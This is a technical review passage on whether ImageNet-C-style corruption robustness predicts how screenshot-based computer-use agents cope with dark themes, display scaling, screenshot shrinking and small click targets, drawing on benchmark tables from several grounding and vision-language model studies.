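*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, drew much the same distinction. It separated corruptions, which degrade the whole image, from "surface variations", which change an object's look cleanly and preserve its basic structure. The surface-variation test used 10,000 icons in 50 categories, collected from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. The 2019 version replaced this test with a different one.

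Three networks were trained on icons in every style except Microsoft's and then tested on Microsoft's icons. To check that they had enough training data, they were also tested on unseen versions of icons in the styles they were trained on. The table also gives the mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) of a larger network from each family.

| Network family | mCE on ImageNet-C | Accuracy, familiar icon styles | Accuracy, unfamiliar icon style |
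|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 76.7% | 97.2% | 58.3% |
| DenseNet | 73.4% | 97.3% | 48.5% |
| ResNeXt | 68.2% | 98.0% | 51.8% |

All three networks recognised nearly every icon in a familiar style and only about half in the unfamiliar one. ResNet, the weakest family on corrupted photographs, did best on the new icons. Using ImageNet-C results to choose a network for a redesigned set of icons would therefore have ruled out the one that worked best.

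Three networks and one missing style are too few to establish a general rule, and the icons measured only 32 by 32 pixels. The two kinds of robustness also don't always conflict. MSDNet, a design that processes coarse and fine structure together, beat ResNet on both the new icons (65.1%) and corrupted photographs (an mCE of 73.6%). Shake-Shake, a training technique that randomly varies how much each branch of the network contributes, raised ResNeXt's accuracy on the unfamiliar style from 51.8% to 76.0% without training it on any Microsoft icons.

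### Small targets and look-alike controls

Another argument is that screenshots differ statistically from photographs. In a typical ImageNet photograph, one object fills much of the frame, and its shape, texture and surroundings all help to identify it. A screenshot is mostly flat colour, sharp edges and small text, and the agent may have to find one control among dozens that look nearly the same.

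Clicking also requires more spatial precision than classifying an image. A classifier can misjudge where a dog's ear ends and still answer "dog", but an agent that aims at the centre of a 16-pixel icon misses if it is off by more than 8 pixels. Once the screenshot has been shrunk from 1920 to 1456 pixels wide, that margin is about 6 pixels, or 0.4% of the image's width. A corruption or a new display scale could shift the model's estimate by that much without making the icon harder to identify.

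Class labels are not perfectly stable either. Hendrycks and Dietterich rescaled photographs in small steps and found that ResNet-18 changed its predicted label between neighbouring steps 15.6% of the time.

Look-alike controls cause a kind of error that a classification test cannot detect. Wang and colleagues point out that buttons, text fields and links share shapes and colours, so they can often be distinguished only by their surroundings. They describe a model confusing the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. In a list of files with a "Delete" button on every row, the buttons may be identical pixel for pixel, so an agent could delete the wrong file even if its encoder described each button perfectly.

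Wang and colleagues examined individual failures and found that some models identified the right element but clicked the wrong part of the screen. Others clicked the words "First Name" instead of the box below them. After the zoom changed, some models clicked whatever was now in the target's old position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't distinguish memorisation from other location errors.

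Robustness on one type of image may not predict robustness on another, even when the corruptions are the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2018 that robustness on corrupted 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The argument from image statistics is strongest against using ImageNet-C scores directly. It is weaker against corruption tests for street scenes and document pages, which already involve small objects, dense text and locating things.

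### ImageNet-C and real display settings

Most of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C imitate problems with cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves, and frost when ice forms on the lens. An agent's software copies the screenshot directly from the computer, so these faults don't normally arise.

The remaining corruptions only partly match display settings, judging by an adapted copy of their code in YAMLE, a machine-learning software library. The copy's listed changes don't concern contrast or brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that contrast in photographs "can be high or low", but the code only lowers it, whereas a high-contrast theme raises it. The code moves every pixel towards the image's average colour, keeping 40% of the pixel's difference from that average at the mildest setting and 5% at the most severe. No corruption inverts the colours.

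The code also only raises brightness, by between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A white page can't get any brighter, but its black text turns grey, so on a typical light screenshot the brightness test is another test of reduced contrast. A dark theme instead makes most of the screen darker.

| Change on a real screen | Nearest ImageNet-C corruption | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dark theme | None | ImageNet-C neither inverts colours nor recolours separate elements |
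| High-contrast theme | Contrast | ImageNet-C only lowers contrast |
| Faint grey text | Contrast | ImageNet-C fades the whole image |
| 70% zoom or 150% scaling | Pixelation | Pixelation leaves objects the same size and in the same place |
| Screenshot shrunk for the model | Pixelation or blur | Shrinking also makes the targets smaller |
| Compressed screenshot | JPEG compression | Close match |

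Pixelation is the most useful of these for studying resizing. The code shrinks the picture to between 60% and 25% of its width and then enlarges it, which removes fine detail much as shrinking a screenshot does. By contrast, 150% scaling makes the software draw larger letters, which may be easier to read.

In Sun and colleagues' desktop tests, pop-up windows and screensaver-like marks cover part of the screen. ImageNet-C tests this kind of obstruction only loosely, through its snow and frost corruptions.

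ImageNet-C doesn't directly measure how models handle dark or high-contrast themes. Models that do well on its 15 corruptions might also do well on inverted colours, but that would need separate evidence.

### The shared encoder

Defenders of corruption research can reply that the agent's vision encoder processes both blurred screens and dark screens, so a more stable encoder should help with both. The sensitivity to low resolution that Zhao and colleagues found fits this reply, because photograph classifiers have the same weakness.

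The reply explains how both kinds of change could cause failures, but it gives no reason to expect a model that withstands one to withstand the other. Geirhos and colleagues' networks processed both types of noise with the same weights, yet performed well on one type and failed on the other.

Agents that share an encoder don't necessarily behave alike either. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models built from it, UI-TARS and GTA1, which differed only in their later training. When instructions named the target, zooming out to 70% lowered scores by 6.2 points for UI-TARS, 3.6 for GTA1 and 3.3 for Qwen. The later training may have altered the encoder, the language model or both, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the difference. It does show that a robustness score for the original model would have been an uncertain guide to the agents built from it.

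Some errors also arise after the encoder has processed the screenshot. Wang and colleagues had UI-TARS and Qwen reason in words before clicking, and both became more accurate at finding a target described by its neighbour. The screenshot was the same with and without the reasoning, so at least some of the necessary information had already reached the language model. A more robust encoder would not have fixed those errors.

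Whole agents vary even more. In tests by Wu and colleagues, visual disturbances reduced OpenManus's performance by 6.2% and AppAgent's by 62.5%. The agents differed in so many ways that Wu and colleagues treat their explanations of the results as exploratory.

Researchers could test the encoder reply directly by making a corrupted version and a re-rendered version of each screen and giving both to the same models. If the models that lost the most accuracy to blur also lost the most to a legible dark theme, even after allowing for their accuracy on ordinary screens, the shared encoder would be a good reason to trust corruption scores. The results from Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues can't be paired in this way because the first group re-rendered web pages, while the second corrupted finished screenshots.

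## The case that training data decides what a model tolerates

A third view is that a model tolerates the kinds of variation it was trained on. An agent trained on thousands of dark-mode screenshots should cope with dark mode, whatever its score on blurred photographs. This view fits the results of Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks learned to handle eight distortions and then failed on a new one.

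The view that training data decides what a model tolerates comes mostly from research on photographs, as do the other two views. Its own weakness is that it can explain any result after the fact. If an agent succeeds in a dark theme, one can say its training covered dark themes, and if it fails, that the coverage was too thin. The view yields a prediction only if someone measures the coverage before the test.

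### CLIP and the source of its robustness

The strongest early evidence came from CLIP, the model that supplied LLaVA 1.5's encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without any ImageNet training by comparing each picture with the category names, a method called zero-shot classification. Used this way, CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%, after years in which other methods had barely reduced it.

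Much of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output for ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely follows the original test, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. So a system's robustness can depend on the data used to train its classifier, even when the encoder stays the same. Agent developers also adapt general models to a narrower kind of image, and those models may lose some robustness in the same way.

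CLIP also did badly on a simple task that its training data barely covered. It reads digitally rendered text well, and such text was common in its training data. But it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a basic classifier working from raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no pictures resembling MNIST's digits.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its robustness could have had other causes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, a training rule that pulls matching items together and pushes others apart.

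To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with their captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. Both models fell close to the same line when plotted by accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, so the captions added no effective robustness.

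The reverse experiment kept the images and removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues took a model pretrained on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

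The other possible causes explained CLIP's robustness no better. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, since Miller and colleagues had found that more data of the same kind usually just moves a model along the line. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no robustness, and over a hundred variations in the prompts produced no real gain. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness.

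Fang and colleagues swapped one whole collection of pictures for another, so their experiments don't show which property of the collection mattered. The Flickr images may have helped because they were more varied, or because some of them resembled the test images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Fang and colleagues also tested only natural shifts, not blur, noise or other synthetic corruptions.

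### Measuring resemblance between training and test

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) studies how image corruptions relate to augmentation, which means adding randomly altered copies of the training images. Mintun and colleagues suspected that keeping ImageNet-C's corruptions out of training was not enough to make the benchmark a fair test, because an augmentation can resemble a corruption without being the same operation.

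The first experiment tested models on motion blur after training each one on small photographs with a single kind of augmentation. Shifting and other geometric augmentations helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help at all. The training procedure sometimes overlaid several altered copies of a picture, which looks like motion blur when each copy has moved a little.

To measure resemblance, they needed to compare the effects of two operations on images. They took a network trained without the special augmentations and used its last hidden layer, which represents each picture as a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. An operation $t$, such as a blur or a shift, then has a description of its own, which is the average change it makes to that list:

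$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two operations are similar if they push the network's representation in the same direction by the same amount, even if they alter quite different pixels. Mintun and colleagues then drew a large sample $A$ of augmentations from a training method and found the one closest to the average version of the corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

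They called $d$ the minimal sample distance. It uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a few relevant examples were enough to keep error low when they trained a model on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. As they reduced the share of training images with impulse noise, the average augmentation moved steadily away from that corruption, but the model's error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero.

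Across 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much in ordinary pictures that the network's representation may not capture a change in it well. A dark theme also changes overall brightness, so the distance measure might need adjusting before anyone uses it on themes.

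If models score well on ImageNet-C because their training images resemble the test images, they should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a normally trained network had about the same error on both tests. The table gives the error of a ResNet-50 on each test.

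| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. DeepAugment with AugMix, the combination that had helped with real camera blur, kept 9.4 points of its 17.1-point advantage. So training on a broad range of changes helps with unfamiliar corruptions, but less than ImageNet-C scores suggest. Even this combination helped unevenly, reducing the error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise but by little more than two on dark specks called inverse sparkles.

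Resemblance explains a good deal of what makes training useful, but the measure fails in some cases, which counts against the simplest form of the third view. Several methods did well on one new type of noise that the measure placed far from the original corruptions. Training on pictures repainted in artistic styles also lost some of its advantage on the new test, although those pictures resemble none of the original corruptions.

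Mintun and colleagues suggest that results carry over when the synthetic change looks like the real one, and probably don't otherwise. This may also explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found that performance on synthetic blur predicted performance on real blur well, while Taori and colleagues found that corruption scores were poor predictors of performance on new photographs. If so, blur tests should better predict how an agent handles a screenshot that has lost detail in resizing than how it handles a dark theme.

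### Scores across model generations

Newer vision-language models learn from larger and more varied collections of images, so on this view they might have become more tolerant of corruption without anyone aiming for it. R-Bench, published by Li, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, tests this tolerance with questions about pictures that have realistic distortions at three levels of severity. *InternVL3* (2025) and *InternVL3.5* (2025) report R-Bench scores for four generations of InternVL, a family of open vision-language models. RealWorldQA, in the last column, is a set of questions about undistorted pictures of real scenes.

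| Generation | R-Bench, 2B model | R-Bench, 8B model | R-Bench, largest model | RealWorldQA, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 74.1 | 64.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 62.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| InternVL3 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 62.4 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 67.5 |

("2B" and "8B" mean two and eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.) Scores rose for three generations and then fell at all three sizes. The 8B model lost 4.4 points on R-Bench between InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, while its average on a group of reasoning and mathematics tests rose from 44.3 to 60.3. Its developers credit the reasoning gains mainly to a new stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers, but this training evidently did not help it with distorted pictures.

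But the R-Bench scores can't show whether the models became more or less robust. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) explains that the reported figure is accuracy on the distorted pictures, averaged over the three levels. The figure isn't adjusted for accuracy on clean pictures. The 8B model's RealWorldQA score rose and fell with its R-Bench score, so much of the movement may reflect how well each generation understands pictures in general. The two tests use different pictures and questions, so subtracting one score from the other would not give a meaningful gap.

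*CLEAR* (2026) makes a similar criticism of R-Bench and offers MMD-Bench, which applies graded degradations to six established tests so that researchers can measure the drop in a model's score as well as the final score. A model can do better overall and still have a larger worst-case drop. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, the 8B version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 4B version on clean MMBench pictures (90.2% against 88.4%) and had a lower mean corruption error (70.8 against 77.5), but its largest drop under any single corruption was larger (30.2 points against 26.3).

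Recognising a distortion is a different skill from reading a distorted picture. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify how a picture has been distorted. The 2024 model Qwen2-VL-7B scored 36.7% and the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.8%, but the higher score doesn't mean the newer model is better at reading blurred pictures.

The InternVL developers suspect that training data caused a different decline, one that matters more for clicking. On a group of tests in which a model has to find a described object in a photograph, their largest model's score fell from 92.3 in the 2.5 generation to 91.4 in the third. They speculate that they expanded the training data without adding examples of this task, which reduced the share of such examples. If they are right, an agent could get worse at locating things while its general scores improve.

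### Training on corrupted pictures

A more direct test is to train a model on corrupted images and see what changes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust-U1*, starting from BAGEL, an open model that can both interpret and generate images. They first trained it to restore ImageNet-C's corrupted images, then rewarded it for restorations that closely matched the originals. Finally, they trained it to answer questions using both the corrupted image and its own restoration.

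The model's overall R-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.577 to 0.740. The largest gain was in captioning, where the score rose from 0.469 to 0.827 even on the mildest distortions. An improvement that large on nearly clean pictures probably reflects better captioning in general. The difference between scores on the mildest and most severe distortions grew for captions, from 0.040 to 0.063, but shrank for multiple-choice questions, from 0.138 to 0.059.

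Tang and colleagues also used three sets of questions with both clean and heavily degraded versions of the same pictures. Comparing scores on the two versions shows how many percentage points degradation lowered accuracy by, before and after training.

| Question set | Gain on clean pictures | Gain on degraded pictures | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 2.8 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
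| MMStar | 1.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

On the first two sets, training roughly halved the drop in score caused by degradation, as the third view predicts. On RealWorldQA, the model improved by about the same amount on clean and degraded pictures, so the gap hardly changed. Judged only by scores on degraded pictures, all three would have looked like similar gains in robustness.

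Even the first two results may not be due to coverage alone, because the model also learned to restore the corrupted pictures and to reason in words during training. Without access to the restored picture, it scored 0.662 on R-Bench, so a little over half of the gain remained. A fairer test of coverage would compare this training with the same amount of training on clean pictures.

### What interface training data covers

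For screenshot agents, the equivalent question is how many training screenshots show dark themes, high-contrast themes and different display scales. Developers tend to report the size and source of their collections, which doesn't show how varied the screenshots look. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) introduced UGround, a grounding model trained on 10 million interface elements in 1.3 million screenshots, with much of the data synthesized from web pages. UGround beat earlier grounding models by up to 20 percentage points, but its architecture had also been adapted slightly, so the training data may not explain all of the gain.

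The impulse-noise experiment suggests that the proportion of dark screenshots need not be large. One per cent of UGround's collection would be 13,000 screenshots. If agents learn themes as Mintun and colleagues' networks learned noise, going from no dark screenshots to one per cent would matter far more than going from one per cent to half. This extrapolates from small photographs, and themes have many more variants than impulse noise because each designer chooses different colours.

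*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) describes part of its data in more detail, listing design templates with the number of images and elements taken from each. Many of the templates imitate familiar products. One modelled on the Apple Music Classical app supplied 160 images with 18,706 elements, a 2025 kit for Google Chrome supplied 14 images with 695, and a 2022 Chrome kit supplied a single image with 39. The list helps show which products an agent has seen. It would need another column to show which themes, because one product can appear in several colour schemes and two products can share one.

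Results for whole agents have a similar limitation. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) tested its grounding model in a GPT-4o agent on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a working desktop. With the larger version of the grounding model, the agent completed 14.6% of tasks overall, 29.4% in the VLC media player and 4.3% in a spreadsheet. These results are broken down by application, but breaking them down by theme or display scale would require running each task again under a different setting.

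More recent training methods also make coverage harder to measure. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that learns largely through multi-step reinforcement learning in closed practice environments (sandboxes). The screens such an agent sees depend on how those environments look and where its own clicks lead. An agent that practises only on desktops with the default theme could complete millions of steps without seeing a dark window. The same training also changes how the agent plans and recovers from mistakes, so a higher score afterwards can't be attributed to the appearance of the screens.

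In Ullrich and colleagues' tests, UI-TARS-1.5's performance collapsed on the dark map page but held up with an ornate script font. Training data could explain both results if it included few dark map pages and some ornate script. Without a record of the training screenshots, neither result tests whether training data decides what a model tolerates.

### Average accuracy and the gap between themes

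A better average on a mixed test can come from either of two changes, and they have different consequences for someone who uses a dark theme. Let $L$ be an agent's accuracy on light screens, $D$ its accuracy on dark ones, and $G = L - D$ the gap between them. If a fraction $d$ of the test screens are dark, the average is

$$A = (1-d)L + dD = L - dG$$

Most published screenshots are light, so this example uses $d = 0.1$. The table compares a hypothetical agent with two retrained versions, one given more light screenshots and the other given some dark ones.

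| Agent | Light screens | Dark screens | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 50% | 68.0% | 20 points |
| More light screenshots | 80% | 60% | 78.0% | 20 points |
| Some dark screenshots | 70% | 68% | 69.8% | 2 points |

The first retrained agent's average score rises by ten points, but the gap between its scores on light and dark screens doesn't change. The second agent nearly closes that gap, yet its average rises by less than two points because only one screen in ten is dark. Even fully closing a 20-point gap would add only two points to the average, a difference many developers wouldn't notice between two versions of a model. The first agent would rank higher on a leaderboard, but a person working in dark mode would do better with the second.

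The gap is also a flawed measure. An agent that scored 40% on both kinds of screen would have no gap but would be worse than any of these. The gap can also stay the same while relative risk changes. The original agent fails 1.7 times as often on dark screens as on light ones, and this ratio rises to 2 for the agent trained on more light screenshots. Effective robustness is a further check. If a line fitted to many agents' scores predicted 63% on dark screens for an agent that scored 80% on light ones, the first retrained agent would fall three points below the line, even though its score on dark screens had risen by ten.

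The same calculation applies to display scales. In a related approach, *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's performance fluctuates across input resolutions, as well as its accuracy. The paper also explores whether further training can make performance more stable.

Published results allow only part of this comparison. For degraded pictures, Tang and colleagues give paired scores from before and after training, which separate the average gain from the gap that remains. For themes, Gong and colleagues' results for nine agents give a rough estimate of each agent's gap. But they used only 20 tasks, and the agents differ in size, design and training as well as in the screens they learned from. Except for Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on altered web pages, the agent studies described so far test finished agents rather than varying only the training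 screenshots.

A decisive experiment would follow the design that Fang and colleagues used for captions. Researchers would train several copies of one base model on the same web pages, with the same instructions and the same number of screenshots. They would vary only the share of pages redrawn in a dark theme, using zero, one, ten and fifty per cent. They would then test every copy on light and dark versions of the same new pages, on a high-contrast theme absent from training, and on blurred screenshots.

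If coverage decides tolerance, the gap on dark pages should close once a small share of the training pages are dark, while the losses from blur stay the same. If robustness is a general property of the encoder, copies that improve on dark pages should also improve on blurred ones. An improvement on the unseen high-contrast theme would mean that the model had learned something about changing colours. Otherwise, developers would have to cover each theme separately.

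## Blur, resizing and display scaling

Results from photographs are more likely to apply to resizing than to any other change on a screen, because shrinking a screenshot removes fine detail much as pixelation does. But "scaling" also refers to settings such as 200% display scaling or 70% browser zoom, which make the software redraw the interface at another size. The image that reaches the model may then have more detail, less detail or the same amount.

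### Shrinking and redrawing

Suppose an icon is $b$ pixels wide at the ordinary 100% setting. On a display $W$ pixels wide with a display scale of $k$, the system draws it $bk$ pixels wide. If the software then shrinks the screenshot to a width of $w$, the model receives an icon of width

$$p = b\,k\,\frac{w}{W}$$

Claude models on the standard tier receive a screenshot of a 4K display (3840×2160) as a 1456×819 image. At 100% display scaling, this shrinks a 16-pixel icon to about 6 pixels wide. At 200%, the icon starts at 32 pixels and ends at about 12, the same as on a 1920×1080 display at 100%. An agent that moves from that display to the 4K one therefore receives almost the same picture at 200% scaling, but icons half as wide at 100%.

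The same shrinking can erase letters. A grid of pixels can represent a striped pattern only if each repeat spans at least two pixels. Reducing 3,840 pixels to 1,456 turns about 2.6 pixels into one, so any pattern that repeats more often than every 5.3 screen pixels is lost. Letter strokes two pixels wide with two-pixel gaps repeat every four pixels, so they merge into grey. At 200% scaling, the same strokes repeat every eight pixels and stay distinct.

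Shrinking a finished screenshot keeps all elements in the same relative positions, but redrawing the interface at a different scale often moves them. At 200% scaling, a display fits a quarter as much of the interface as at 100%, so a button may move below the visible part of the page. Zooming a browser out to 70% fits more of the page on the screen, but everything on it is smaller and may move.

### Input limits and developers' advice

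How much detail an agent loses depends on the model it uses. The limits used in this table come from Anthropic's *Vision* and OpenAI's guide to image inputs, and the icon widths follow from the formula.

| Model and setting | Width of the image received from a 4K screen | 16-pixel icon at 100% scaling | Same icon at 200% scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1,456 pixels | 6 pixels | 12 pixels |
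| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 2,100 pixels | 9 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,576 pixels | 11 pixels | 21 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 3,840 pixels | 16 pixels | 32 pixels |

The high-resolution tier covers Claude 4.7 and later models. GPT-6 Astra sizes images according to the "original" setting by default, and OpenAI recommends that setting for operating a computer. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Computer use* gave better click accuracy as a reason. For the newest models, then, shrinking screenshots is partly the developer's choice, made to save money and time, since larger images use more tokens.

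Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names mistakes in converting coordinates as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions, because Anthropic's servers shrank oversized screenshots and developers' programs didn't always allow for it. The current version of Anthropic's computer-use tool rejects an oversized screenshot instead, so developers have to shrink it themselves. Google's computer-use model returns normalized coordinates, which the developer's code scales to the size of the browser window.

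Anthropic's advice to use a display of 1024×768 or 1280×720 for general desktop tasks also relies on the difference between shrinking a screenshot and redrawing the desktop. A desktop drawn at 1280×720 gives the model a 16-pixel icon at full size. A 4K screenshot shrunk to 1280×720 has the same number of pixels, but the icon is only about 5 pixels wide.

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.7 handled large and medium-sized controls reliably at all the resolutions it recommends, but had trouble with checkboxes, small toggles and similar targets. Common resizing algorithms gave identical results, so performance apparently depends on how many pixels are left for the target and little on the resizing method. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for these tests.

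### Training size and test size

A model can also do badly because objects appear at a size that was rare in its training data. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) examined this problem in ImageNet classifiers. Software usually cuts a random rectangle out of each training photograph and resizes it to a standard size, but takes one large crop from the middle of each test photograph.

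*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) works through typical numbers. A training crop covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area, or 54% on average. The test crop covers 87.5% of the width and height, which is about 77% of the area if the photograph is square. A smaller crop resized to the same standard size makes an object look bigger. Comparing a training crop of average area with the test crop, the object's width differs by a factor of

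$$\sqrt{0.77/0.54} \approx 1.19$$

A dog that is 100 pixels wide in the test image would be about 119 pixels wide in the training crop. The network therefore has to recognise the dog at a smaller size than in training, even though the test image is sharp.

Changing the test resolution changes this apparent size, so more pixels help only up to a point. The researchers retrained the final layer of a network and measured its accuracy at six test resolutions. Accuracy rose from 52.8% at the smallest to a peak of 77.1% at the third, then fell to 71.7% at the largest. Adjusting the layers that normalise the network's internal signals, and retraining on images cropped as they are for testing, raised accuracy at the largest resolution to 73.0% but left the peak at 77.1%. In a follow-up paper of the same name, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) showed that correcting the mismatch still helped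 newer classifiers. The smallest of these reached 79.3% on ImageNet, half a point above a version trained on 300 million additional images.

Enlarging an interface could cause errors if a model learned mostly from small icons, because very large ones may be unfamiliar to it. Corruption tests give no reason to expect these errors, since enlargement destroys no detail. Anthropic recommends 1280×720 partly because that standard resolution appears in models' training data.

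### Low-resolution and blurred screenshots

Zhao and colleagues applied corruptions directly to screenshots and left the interface unchanged, so their study is the closest test of the first view. They used ScreenSpot-v2, a set of phone, desktop and web screenshots with one target each, and chose corruptions they thought could plausibly occur on a screen: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, colour shifts and contrast changes. None of these reduced performance much, and the largest drop was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas under blur.

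Low resolution was far worse. The researchers limited each picture to about 200,000 pixels, the same total as a 448×448 image. A 1920×1080 screenshot shrunk to that limit would measure roughly 597×336, well below the 960×540 that Anthropic treats as a minimum. An icon 16 pixels wide would shrink to about 5. The table gives the percentage of targets each model located correctly.

| Target | UGround-V1, full size | UGround-V1, low resolution | OS-Atlas, full size | OS-Atlas, low resolution |
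|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone text | 96.2 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 72.4 |
| Phone icons | 83.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 41.2 |
| Desktop text | 94.9 | 85.1 | 92.8 | 48.5 |
| Desktop icons | 75.7 | 55.0 | 66.4 | 26.4 |
| Web text | 91.9 | 65.8 | 89.3 | 43.2 |
| Web icons | 78.3 | 50.7 | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Average | 86.8 | 70.2 | 82.3 | 44.9 |

Shrinking barely lowered UGround's score on phone text, which designers make large enough to read at arm's length, but lowered it by 26 points on web text. The frequency account predicts this difference, because small letters depend on the fine detail that shrinking removes. The results don't show that shrinking is inherently more harmful than blur, because the comparison depends on the strength of each, and a wide enough blur would make any label unreadable.

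The comparison between models fits less well with the idea that systems inherit their weaknesses from a shared encoder. UGround-V1 and OS-Atlas are both built on Qwen2-VL, and their average scores at full size were within five points of each other. At low resolution, OS-Atlas lost 37 points and UGround-V1 lost 17. The difference arose after the base model, presumably from the screens each model was trained on or from how it was trained.

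SeeClick, an older grounding model that always works at the lower resolution, located 52.1% of the targets there, more than OS-Atlas did. On high-resolution professional software, however, OS-Atlas scored 18.9% and SeeClick 1.1%. A generally weaker model can do better at the image size it was built for, which is another example of the mismatch between training and test size. A single robustness score would therefore not be enough to choose between these two models, because the choice also depends on how many pixels the agent will receive.

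### Small targets in professional software

The scores on professional software come from *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The team asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to capture their screens during ordinary work and mark a target. This produced 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications on Windows, macOS and Linux. The team preferred displays larger than 1920×1080, and screenshots from people working with two monitors span both.

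They also turned monitor scaling off, so the test measures the hardest version of the 4K example, in which everything stays at 100% and looks tiny. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot, whose pictures often show only part of a screen. A square covering 0.07% of the image is 76 pixels wide on a 4K display and 12 pixels wide in the 200,000-pixel image that SeeClick works from.

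No model did well at first. OS-Atlas had the highest score, 18.9%, finding 28.1% of the text targets but only 4.0% of the icons. GPT-4o, a much stronger general model, scored 0.8%. Scores have risen quickly since then, and the highest that Wang and colleagues cited in April 2026 was 80.5%.

Small size was probably a large part of the difficulty. When Li and colleagues sorted the targets in the easier ScreenSpot-v2 by size, all four models they examined were less accurate on smaller targets. But ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't isolate size, because specialist programs are also crowded and many of their icons have meanings that rarely appear in training data from the web. A person who doesn't know the statistics package Stata would also struggle to find the right button at any magnification. Separating the effect of size from these other causes would require testing models on the same screens at 100%,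 150% and 200% scaling, but ScreenSpot-Pro contains only screens recorded at 100%.

### Cropping before clicking

If shrinking a screenshot removes detail that the display still shows, an agent can recover it by cropping. A 1024×1024 piece of a 4K screenshot fits within even the standard limit for Claude models, so a 16-pixel icon inside it stays at its original size.

Li and colleagues tried this with OS-Atlas. In the simplest method, ReGround, the model makes a first guess from the whole screenshot, the software crops the area around that guess, and the model answers again from the crop. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% without further training. It rose from 28.1% to 55.7% on text targets and from 4.0% to 15.1% on icons.

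The best crop size differed between models:

| Crop | OS-Atlas-7B | UGround-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| 512×512 | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| 768×768 | 34.2% | 28.8% |
| 1024×1024 | 40.2% | 28.2% |
| 1280×1280 | 40.1% | 26.3% |

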